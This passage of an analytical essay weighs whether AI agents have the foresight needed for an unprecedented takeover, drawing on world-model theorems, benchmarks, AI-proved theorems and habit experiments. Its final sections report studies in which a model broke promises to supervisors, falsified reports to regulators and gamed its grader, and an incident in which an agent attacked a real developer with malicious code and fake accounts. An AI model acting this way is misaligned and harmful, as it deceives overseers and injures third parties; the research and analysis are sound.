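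The theorem is also about general ability. An AI that could carry out only one particular plan wouldn't need to contain a recoverable model.

The theorem also does not show that the agent uses its model. "Contain" means only that the information can be recovered from the agent's choices. An agent could consist of an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation. A researcher could calculate the probabilities from the table, even though the agent never simulates anything. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they proved that a model exists, not that the agent plans with it.

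For the takeover debate, the most serious limitation is that the researcher learns what the agent knows about an action from goals that involve that action. Success at every goal that uses familiar actions doesn't guarantee that the agent knows anything about an action nobody has tried. The critics would first have to show that the agent is competent with untried actions, which the skeptic denies.

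### Agents that gamble and can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of the assumptions. Richens and colleagues had considered only agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes showed that the result also holds for agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that knows nothing about the lever can choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin, which always gives it at least half the best possible chance of success.

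He also found simpler goals that work. The researcher can have the agent choose between getting food on all of r pulls and getting none on m pulls. At the 80% lever, a perfect agent would choose food on seven pulls in a row (21% likely) over no food on a single pull (20%), but it would reject food on eight in a row (17%). From those two choices alone, the researcher can tell that the probability is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

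The extension to agents that can't see the whole state is more limited than it sounds. Its goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent might be optimal without knowing the true probabilities. The extension also still assumes a finite and unchanging world, which excludes opponents who adapt.

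### Language models as simulators

Researchers can also test predictions directly, without relying on the theorem. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, 16 language models read records of AI agents at work on computers and predicted what each agent would see after its next action. Another model compared the predictions in 2,170 such cases with what actually appeared, and graded them for accuracy, consistency, format and other qualities. The specially trained simulator scored 58.71 out of 100 and GPT-5.4, a general model, scored 58.25. These scores are average grades, not the percentage of predictions that were right. All the models were worst at imitating a search engine, where the best score was 37.82. That seems to be mostly because they lacked information, since a model can't work out what is on a web page today by reasoning.

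Some of what the models learned about prediction carried over to other domains. After simulator training only on predicting command-line output, one model's score rose by 14.2 points on the command line, 11.5 on software engineering and 11.8 on search.

Training a model only to predict the next result, with no practice at using tools, also raised the share of a set of command-line tasks it solved from 33% to 40%. The predictions it wrote down during these tasks were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before the training. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it tried variations on that until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the unknown address before checking the route, so it added the address to the list of known recipients,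 which fixed the problem.

This is good evidence against the view that language models have no foresight. But the mail server is a poor example of an unprecedented task, because manuals and forum posts explain how such servers work.

A model can also learn to write predictions without learning to foresee what will happen. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of agents looking ahead. The model learned the format, but its predictions were often wrong or misleading. Training it first on many records that included summaries of what happened next reduced the problem. An agent's predictions therefore have to be checked against the results before they can be taken as proof of foresight.

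### Agents that ignore a perfect simulator

Even accurate predictions don't help an agent that doesn't use them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models test an action in an exact copy of their environment before taking it. The tasks included Sokoban, crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, moving around a house and controlling a robot arm. The table shows five of the models.

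| Model | Tasks in which it used the copy | Success without the copy | Success with the copy available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average, and only slightly. Forcing the models to simulate before every action made the results worse. The models often got stuck in loops of simulating and replanning, and those that consulted the copy most tended to fail.

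Since the copy never made a mistake, bad predictions can't explain the failures. The models were bad at choosing when to request a prediction and at using the result. This supports the skeptic by showing that an agent can have a perfect world model available and gain nothing from it. However, nobody had trained these models to use a simulator, and most of them are now old. GPT-5 also did better with the copy than without it, both on the frozen lake (89% against 77%) and in Sokoban (14% against 6%), which suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve.

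### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, comes closer to testing AI in unfamiliar situations. The player sees a grid of colored squares and a list of permitted actions, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score compares how many actions the AI needs with how many people need the first time they play, and 100% means the AI matches people on every level of every game.

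The best models scored about half a percent on ARC-AGI-3 at launch and 7.78% in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness (Digital Matters, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with a special setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

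The harness matters partly because it affects what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of one game when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed its long record of play. No leading model had got past the first level of that game before.

Zeng and colleagues built a harness that is more informative about foresight. It has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan by running it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. Its weights were the same, and the only other help was a second try, with more reasoning, at games where it did badly. Claude models reached 99%.

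The program is a world model, and planning inside it is counterfactual simulation. The AI built the model itself, for games it had to work out from scratch. The low scores in the spring therefore showed only that language models didn't model an unfamiliar world well without help, not that they can't model one. A developer who wanted a capable agent would presumably provide that help.

Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, tested whether such written rules matter by removing them. Their small model played Minesweeper without instructions and revised its own list of rules every few games. Its success rate rose to 54%, but a version that kept no rules hardly improved. The model may have recognized Minesweeper, since the game is famous. That is less of a worry with ARC-AGI-3.

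These results refute any version of step 4 in which AI can't predict in unfamiliar settings. They don't address the skeptic's hardest case, where the AI must know what an action does before anyone has tried it. In ARC-AGI-3, the player can press a button to see what it does, and a wasted move only slightly lowers efficiency. The AI learns what each action does from small trials and then predicts the results of sequences it hasn't tried.

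### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tournaments test prediction outside games. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model on its ForecastBench test still trailed superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The model's error score was 0.101, and the superforecasters' was 0.081. Based on the trend, the institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026.

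Because the events haven't happened yet, the answers can't be in the models' training data. But most forecasting questions are about what will happen in the ordinary course of events, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates. A forecaster can answer many of them from regularities, without knowing what would happen if somebody intervened. For example, seeing people carry umbrellas helps predict rain, even though handing out umbrellas wouldn't cause it. An AI could match the superforecasters and still be poor at predicting the results of its own untried actions.

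### Predictions about untried actions

The critics need evidence of accurate predictions about interventions that are demonstrably unlike anything in the training data. The closest evidence so far may be Jaffe and Sherburn's test of how well models predict the scores of new AI experiments, but those experiments were mostly variations on well-known methods.

The method of Richens and colleagues could be made into a stricter test. Researchers would train an agent in an artificial world after removing every example of certain actions. They would then describe one of the missing actions, perhaps by showing the agent a lever's wiring, and offer it pairs of alternatives like those in the table of lever pulls. Its choices would show what probabilities it assigns to the results before it has tried the action. The researchers could then pull the lever a few thousand times and compare those probabilities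 with how often each result occurs.

An agent could do fairly well by assuming that a new lever works like the most similar old one, so its predictions would have to be more accurate than that assumption. The best tests would be cases where the assumption fails, such as a lever that looks like the food lever but has its wires crossed. If the agent got those right, step 4 would be false for at least some untried actions. If its predictions became no more accurate than the assumption as the levers became stranger, the skeptic would be right that it had learned only to extend familiar cases.

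Researchers can run the same test outside artificial worlds, using unpublished results from laboratory experiments or trials of new policies. Showing that an intervention is unlike the training data is harder there, because the data include much of what people have ever written and there is no agreed measure of similarity.

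## What counts as unprecedented for a learned model

How closely a new chess position resembles a famous one depends on how we measure similarity. Moving one pawn a single square leaves the position almost identical when compared square by square, but the pawn may now block the winning move. Swapping the colors and turning the board around changes most of the occupied squares, but the best plan stays the same.

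Step 1 of the skeptic's argument has the same problem. No training set contains a takeover, but the argument holds only if a takeover is *far* from what training sets contain, and "far" has no meaning without a measure of distance. Machine-learning researchers have a strict geometric definition, which is useless here, and a looser one that depends on the model.

### A definition that makes almost everything new

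Researchers describe each example by a list of numbers and treat the list as a point in space. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so it is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model *interpolates* if a new example lies inside the hull of its training examples, and *extrapolates* if the example lies outside.

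With one dimension this matches common sense. Suppose the training examples are the heights of 99 people. The hull is the range from the shortest to the tallest, and a new person falls outside it only if he or she is the shortest or tallest of the hundred, which has a 2% chance. Now suppose we record d unrelated measurements of each person. To be inside the hull, the new person must at least be within the range on every one of them, so

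> chance of being inside the hull ≤ 0.98ᵈ.

The chance that a person isn't extreme on any measurement is 82% for 10 measurements, 13% for 100 and 0.004% for 500, so almost everybody is extreme in some respect if we take enough measurements.

More examples make a new point more likely to fall inside their convex hull, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball. When d is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. That is about 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions, and a number with about 460 digits for 3,072 dimensions.

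A neural network converts the pixels of each picture into a more useful list of numbers, called a representation, but new pictures can fall outside the hull of the training pictures even in this representation. Balestriero and his coauthors tested this with a trained network that represents a picture by 512 numbers. They picked some of those numbers at random and checked what share of new photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. The share was 90% with 10 of the numbers, 26% with 20, and only 1% with 30.

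This definition doesn't help a skeptic much. It makes step 1 true, since a takeover is surely outside the hull, but a new photograph of a cat is also outside it, and the network labels that correctly. Step 2, which limits learned habits to situations that resemble the record, would then be false. The definition doesn't help critics who want to say that AI extrapolates all the time either, because it counts even labeling the cat as extrapolation. It's a little awkward that LeCun, the best-known defender of steps 3 and 4, helped to remove this support for step 2, although his own case rests on foresight and doesn't need that support.

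### Distance from the nearest example

Distance from the nearest example seems a better measure of unfamiliarity than whether a point lies outside the examples' convex hull. If 1,000 examples are evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of one meter, any new point on the circle lies outside their hull, although it is never more than about 3 millimeters from one of them. The center of the circle is inside the hull but a full meter from every example, and most people would say that the center is the unfamiliar place. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also uses a two-dimensional picture to explain why new points end up outside the hull.

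Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and small photographs, then used a second network to compress their representations from 128 numbers to 16. In the compressed space, about half of the new images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. Whether an image was inside the hull was a poor predictor of whether the network would classify it correctly. Its distance from the training images was a much better predictor, and the effect was stronger in the better networks.

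This is the usual alternative, and it's closer to what skeptics mean. But whether an image falls inside the hull depends on the space used to represent it. When Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the representations to 4 or 8 numbers, which was generally enough to preserve the networks' accuracy, nearly all the new images were inside the hull, the opposite of what Balestriero and his coauthors had found. He explains how the space can change the result using two neurons that respond most strongly to different values of a stimulus, such as the pitch of a note. A pitch halfway between two training pitches lies between them on the scale of pitch. But when each pitch is plotted as a pair of neural responses, the pitches form a curve, and the straight line between the two training examples misses all the pitches in between.

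Measuring distance in a model's own representation also risks circularity. The networks that generalized best were the ones whose representations put new images close to old ones, so a short distance is partly just a description of success. A takeover might be remote in a weak model's representation but close to running a company in a stronger model's. The claim that habits work only near the training data could then never be wrong, because "near" would mean wherever the habits work.

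### Four kinds of novelty

A single distance also combines kinds of novelty that cause different problems. Someone who has learned to drive in one town can meet at least four of them.

1. *New surface details.* The cars and shop signs are different, but the driver does the same things as before.
2. *New combinations of known parts.* The driver takes an unfamiliar route made up of ordinary turns and junctions.
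3. *New parts.* The driver comes to a drawbridge and has never seen or heard of one.
4. *Changed rules of cause and effect.* There is ice on the road, and the brake pedal no longer stops the car.

Distance measures work worst when the rules have changed. An icy road can look exactly like a wet one, so the distance from the nearest example may be close to zero even though the old response is dangerously wrong. The same action now has a different result, which a measure that compares only situations leaves out.

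Critics would put a takeover mostly under the first two kinds. The names, the computer systems and the order of the steps would be new, but each step would be a familiar sort of work. They can cite the experiments in which models trained on some combinations handled others. Skeptics would say that a takeover also needs new parts, perhaps a technology that doesn't exist yet. They would add that the rules would change, because people who discover what an AI is doing may stop behaving as they do in the training data.

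Some of this disagreement is about how finely to divide a plan into parts. Persuading an official is familiar, but persuading an official who knows that an AI is asking, and that other AIs have lied, may not be. If the parts are small enough, none of them are new, since every written plan consists of known words. So the list doesn't settle where a takeover belongs, but it makes the dispute more specific. The skeptic needs evidence that a takeover involves new parts or changed rules, and that AI handles these badly.

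### Open problems as a test

Mathematics in 2026 provides the best evidence so far about new parts. Models solved problems that nobody had solved before, so they couldn't have copied the solutions.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The successes weren't mainly lucky finds of a single exception to a conjecture. Of the 372 results that OpenAI published together on October 6, only 78, about a fifth, were counterexamples (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

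People have developed the most techniques for famous problems, so to determine whether AI invented anything, we have to look at the proofs rather than count the problems solved.

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very intensely but only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than at the worst one. Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The AI proof covers every dimension, and its key is a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews. Introducing an auxiliary equation is an old technique in this field, so this new one could reasonably count as either a new combination or a new part.

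The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that move every point of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In finite-dimensional spaces with complex numbers, every operator maps some line through the origin into itself, and mathematicians use such lines to break complicated operators into simple pieces. For decades they didn't know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind most used in physics, must map some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. On December 2, Anthropic published a five-page proof by its model Claude that the answer is no. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace as the limit of simpler operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces.

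The proof has clear precedents. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators of this kind in the 1980s for a broader class of spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on a Spanish mathematics blog, explains that Claude also read a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier version of the problem on November 5, while it was working on the proof. It had its own proof nine days later. Claude's construction links copies of the same block by small disturbances, whereas OpenAI's keeps its building blocks separate. Claude's approach looks like a known part with one crucial change, and a lot of good human mathematics is done the same way.

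### Old tricks and an alien code

Mathematicians' reactions to OpenAI's October 6 release give evidence both for and against calling its solutions unprecedented. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized one of his favorite tricks, replacing a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics, in the solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". This is recombination, but the distance between the problems astonished Sauer, who called the solutions deeply creative. He also mentioned the common view that human mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

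OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, led to a dispute over credit. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that the company first presented the solution as 88 hours of work by its AI, then acknowledged the contribution of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The article's headline quotes the claim "the method is ours". In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Brumfiel (2026) reports that mathematicians said they weren't learning much from the solution. That could be because its ideas were already familiar, or because nobody had extracted them yet.

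The best testimony that the proof contains new parts comes from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent Aaronson on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a scheme for encoding information), different from the two codes specialists would expect, and called it "alien craziness".

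These were first impressions. Aaronson wrote the next day that people had understood almost none of the proofs, and Moshkovitz complained that the paper's citations were often irrelevant, which makes it harder to trace where an idea came from. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* still described its newest manuscripts as "raw research data". It is too early to say what share of the ideas is new. Still, the results are very hard to reconcile with a version of step 2 in which learned systems fail whenever the task as a whole has no precedent. Moshkovitz's account suggests that AI can also produce new parts.

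### Free attempts and instant checking

A skeptic can accept all of this and reply that mathematics is unusually forgiving of failure. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%, or 6% if we count only complete solutions. The roughly 3,600 failures wasted some computing time, but they alerted nobody, and the problems can all be tried again. These were some of the hardest questions in mathematics, so the rate doesn't carry over to other work. But even though a 9% success rate is impressive across 4,000 problems, someone who could try only one plan would probably fail at that rate.

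A proof can also be checked before anything depends on it. The program Lean accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. Within four days of Anthropic's release, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) had run the proof through three independent checkers and confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem. No program can provide the same assurance that a plan involving people will work.

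Even undetected mistakes in proofs do limited damage. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes. Other mathematicians found a gap in the argument within days, and the two withdrew their paper and published a useful part of it in 2016. OpenAI had withdrawn three of its 372 proofs and repaired 14 others by the time Leech and colleagues wrote about them. A conspirator who finds a gap in the plan after acting on it usually can't go back and correct it.

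A deeper difference between mathematics and the rest of the world is that a mathematician can establish what follows from a definition by reasoning, with nothing left to test. An AI that invents a strange code can work out what the code does in the same way, but if it invents a strange machine, it may reason perfectly and still be wrong because it didn't know how some material behaves. The rules of mathematics also never change, so even a complete list of AI proofs would contain no example of the fourth kind of novelty.

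The proofs do show some foresight. A long proof, like a twenty-step plan, can't be found by trying steps at random, so the models must have some way of telling which early steps are likely to help later. But they worked with known rules and could retry without consequence. Their success doesn't show that an AI could foresee the results of an untried action in a world where it gets only one attempt.

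### What would settle it

To remove the circularity, researchers would have to choose a measure of likeness and publish it before testing anything. They could measure how far each of several hundred new tasks is from the training data, using representations from models other than the one being tested, and check whether success falls as distance grows. A steep fall would give skeptics the measure required for step 2. If distance did not predict success, they would have to say what else they mean by "resembles".

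In mathematics, specialists could trace the main ideas of a proof to their earliest sources without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. They would need to agree beforehand on how much counts as one idea. If AI proofs contained untraceable ideas about as often as human proofs of similar problems, it would be hard to argue that AI only recombines existing ideas.

No proof covers changed rules, so they need a different test. Researchers could let an agent practice at length in an artificial world, then change what some familiar actions do. They would tell the agent the cause of the change but not its effects, like telling a driver only that the temperature has fallen below freezing. The agent would then get one attempt at a task that depends on the changed actions. If it adjusted its behavior before experiencing any of the new effects, it would show that it can adapt to changed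 rules without practicing under them.

To classify a takeover, skeptics and critics could start from the same threat model, a specified account of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe, and separately mark each step with one of the four kinds of novelty. They would probably agree about many steps, and the steps they marked differently would be the ones worth turning into experiments.

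## Whether AI agents act from habit or for results

According to step 2 of the skeptic's argument, learned habits work only where the situation resembles the record. The skeptic needs "habit" to mean something close to what psychologists mean by it, which is an action that an agent repeats regardless of what the result is now worth. If the word covered everything an agent has learned, it would include planning, and an agent that has learned to choose actions by their results may cope where no stored response fits. Psychologists can test whether an agent acts from habit or for results, and AI researchers have started to borrow their methods.

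### Rats that kept pressing

The standard test is outcome devaluation, which the example of the two levers illustrated. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a classic version in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind for free. Then they took the lever away and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, until it refused that kind. Finally they returned the lever, which no longer delivered food. Rats pressed it less if they had learned to refuse the pellets they once worked for than if they had learned to refuse the free ones.

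Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Withholding food during the test also matters, because if pressing had still delivered the bad pellets, even a rat with nothing but habits would have learned to stop. These rats knew that pressing produced a certain pellet and that this pellet made them ill, but they had never experienced the two together, so they had to combine the two facts.

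In 1982 Adams varied how much rats practiced pressing a lever for food pellets. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets were worthless to them. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. Long practice had turned an action chosen for its result into a habit. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on decision-making in the brain, reports that later studies have generally found the same shift. When researchers disrupt the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, animals still work less for a reward that has lost its value.

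A rat that fails this test may keep pressing the lever for reasons other than habit. It might never have learned to dislike the pellets, or it might have forgotten which pellets the lever delivers. Experimenters therefore have to rule out both possibilities before they attribute the pressing to habit.

### Why practice produces habits, and when it doesn't

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain estimates the value of an action both from a model and from stored values, and acts on the less uncertain estimate. Early in training, that is the model's estimate, because the model makes better use of a few experiences, while stored values need many repetitions to become accurate. But looking ahead with the model introduces some error at every step, and practice doesn't remove all of it. After long practice in stable surroundings, the stored values are therefore more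 reliable.

This account is a problem for the skeptic, because it implies that habits lose control when the surroundings change. Mugan and colleagues describe rats that run through a maze and turn left or right for food, following a rule that the experimenters change without warning. At first the rats hesitate at difficult junctions and look back and forth. With practice they stop hesitating and run the same path every time, but they hesitate again after the rule changes. An animal that usually acts from habit may start planning as soon as its routine fails. Nobody knows whether AI agents switch in this way, so we couldn't infer how an agent behaves in new situations from evidence of habit in its everyday work.

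Practice doesn't reliably produce habits in people either. In *When can an AI agent serve as a model of human psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) recount how de Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy people by training them far beyond what they needed to learn a task, and failed every time. An earlier experiment by Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had seemed to succeed. One possible reason for the failures is that people had time to think. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) found that well-practiced people did make habitual errors when they had to respond within a fraction of a second. A language model that reasons in writing before it acts also has time to think, so it might pass a devaluation test when it reasons first and fail when it doesn't.

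### An agent that passes without looking ahead

The successor representation, which multiplies stored expectations of future visits by current rewards, also lets an agent pass the devaluation test. Suppose the left corridor leads through room 1 to a box of food worth 10, and the right corridor leads through room 2 to a box of water worth 2. The agent has stored one expected visit to the food from the left corridor and one to the water from the right. If the food becomes worthless, the value of the left corridor immediately drops from 10 to 0, and the agent goes right.

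Suppose the food keeps its value, but an experimenter swaps the boxes. She lets the agent discover this by starting it inside each room, never in the corridors. The agent updates what it expects from the rooms, but its stored expectation for the left corridor still includes a visit to the food, so it goes left and gets the water. An agent with a full world model would combine the facts that the left corridor leads to room 1 and that room 1 now leads to water, so it would go right.

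In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues tested people on both kinds of change. People adapted better to changed rewards than to changed routes, which suggests that even humans partly rely on stored expectations of this sort. The changed routes matter more for the takeover debate, because an agent carrying out an unprecedented plan mostly needs to know what its actions lead to. A devaluation test changes only what the results are worth. Passing it shows that an agent isn't merely repeating rewarded responses, but not that it could foresee the effects of an untried action.

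### Planning behavior without a built-in model

Training an agent without an explicit world model doesn't necessarily produce habits, as the Sokoban network shows. Psychologists had a simpler test for habits, a game with two successive choices. The player first picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally to the other, and the chance of finding treasure on each planet changes over time. Suppose the player picks ship A, but it flies to ship B's usual planet, and the player finds treasure there. A player who only repeats rewarded choices picks ship A again, while a player with a model of the game picks ship B because it is more likely to return to that planet.

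In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues used a model-free method to train a network with memory on a version of this task. After they froze its weights, the network chose like the player with a model. Schulz and Scheuber mention that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, later showed similar signs of planning when researchers gave it such a task in text. Both systems are now of historical interest, but they show that reward training and text prediction can produce more than habits.

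They are weaker evidence of foresight because, as Akam and colleagues pointed out in 2015, an agent can produce the same pattern with a rule such as "while planet B is rich, take ship B." The rule requires the agent to keep track of which planet is rich, but not to look ahead when it chooses. GPT-3's training data may also have included descriptions of the task, which was already well known in psychology.

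### Measuring goal-directedness

AI researchers have more often asked how hard a model tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They compute it as

> (actual score − score of random actions) ÷ (best score its abilities allow − score of random actions).

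One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. Suppose random choices give a 15-centimeter tower, the model's abilities would allow 18 centimeters, and it builds a 17-centimeter tower. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. The researchers estimated what a model's abilities allowed by testing it on each part of the task separately. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements within a larger task than when measuring was the whole task.

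The formula separates effort from ability, but not habit from foresight. Adams's well-practiced rats would have scored highly on pressing for food until the food lost its value. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with another of their metrics, the number of times a model measures a block. A model may keep measuring to improve its estimate or because it is stuck in a loop.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to a test for habit. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, move through grids to a goal. Reflecting or rotating a grid didn't significantly change the model's performance, so it wasn't relying on a particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and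 left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

One could interpret this as a habit, since keys in games are usually worth having, but Arghal and colleagues don't draw that inference. The instructions explained what keys and doors do, so the model may instead have misjudged whether it would need the key. Before calling this a habit, we would want evidence that training had rewarded the model for collecting keys and that it had correctly judged this one to be useless.

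### A devaluation test for AI agents

Schulz and Scheuber have designed an experiment that would address both points, though nobody has run it. They are interested in compulsive behavior. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder are more likely than healthy people to keep responding for rewards they have been told are worthless, and psychologists disagree about whether the patients' habits are too strong or their grasp of results is too weak.

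In the proposed experiment, an AI agent earns rewards by responding to cues. One copy gets brief training, and an identical copy gets long training. The researchers then make the reward worthless, either by telling the agent that it is or by silently setting it to zero in a separate phase. They then test both copies without feedback, as Adams and Dickinson did. Because the copies differ only in their training, individual differences can't explain the result, whereas they could with rats.

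If an agent keeps responding for a worthless reward, the researchers run two more tests to help find out why. They ask the agent which result each response earns, and they silence the part of the network that links the cue directly to the response.

| Explanation | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of results | After silencing the direct link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits too strong | The failure appears only after long training | Intact | The agent stops responding for the worthless reward |
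| Grasp of results too weak | Little difference | Impaired | The agent keeps responding |

The biggest complication is that language models have read about such experiments. A model that has read that well-trained rats keep pressing might keep responding in imitation of them. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber would ask models from other developers to predict the result from a description of the experiment. If these models predict it correctly, the result can't show whether the tested model has a real habit or is imitating the literature. The researchers would also describe the training in words to a copy of the model that had never received it. If that copy behaved like the trained one, reading alone could explain the behavior.

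The concern is realistic. In an earlier study, GPT-4 scored as more anxious on a questionnaire after reading stories of trauma and less anxious after relaxation texts. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person would score, and the models predicted both the direction and the size of these changes. The silencing test avoids the problem because the agent reads the same text before and after. But it works only if researchers can find a separate link from cue to response, and a large language model may not have one.

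### More training, more sensitivity

The closest existing experiment is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers wanted or what its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, would reward.

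The researchers made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents never described how an AI behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and received a coding task it could finish only by breaking the promise.

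| Version of the model | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | When it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern, as did harmless choices of coding style. Beliefs about the grader had more influence on coding style as training went on, while the model's responses to conflicts between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little.

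If reinforcement learning had affected the model as practice affected Adams's rats, the late version should have responded less to what its actions would earn, but it responded much more. This comparison is an inference, since Højmark and colleagues weren't testing for habits. They also changed the model's beliefs about *which* action earns the reward, whereas devaluation changes what the reward is worth. The results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The late version might also have absorbed the documents better, though the researchers examined this and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the change.

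The models may differ from the rats because they practiced different things. A rat that presses one lever 500 times can rely on one response. No single response works across the huge variety of tasks a model trains on, but Højmark and colleagues point out that working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly all of them. Daw, Niv and Dayan's account implies that such varied training should favor choosing actions by their results.

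A skeptic could still call this a habit of pleasing graders, and that may be right. But a habit of pursuing a certain result leaves the agent free to change its methods, whereas Step 2 requires the methods themselves to be habits.

### An attack that new facts didn't stop

The best recent evidence that AI agents act from habit comes from an accident during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. The test ran with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the challenge that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code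 to a real person's software project and used fake accounts to press that person to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the people it targeted as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack by replaying the episode with simulated tools. They edited the summary the model had been working from, adding as many as 16 statements that implied or stated outright that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four statements added, the model, when asked separately, answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 statements.

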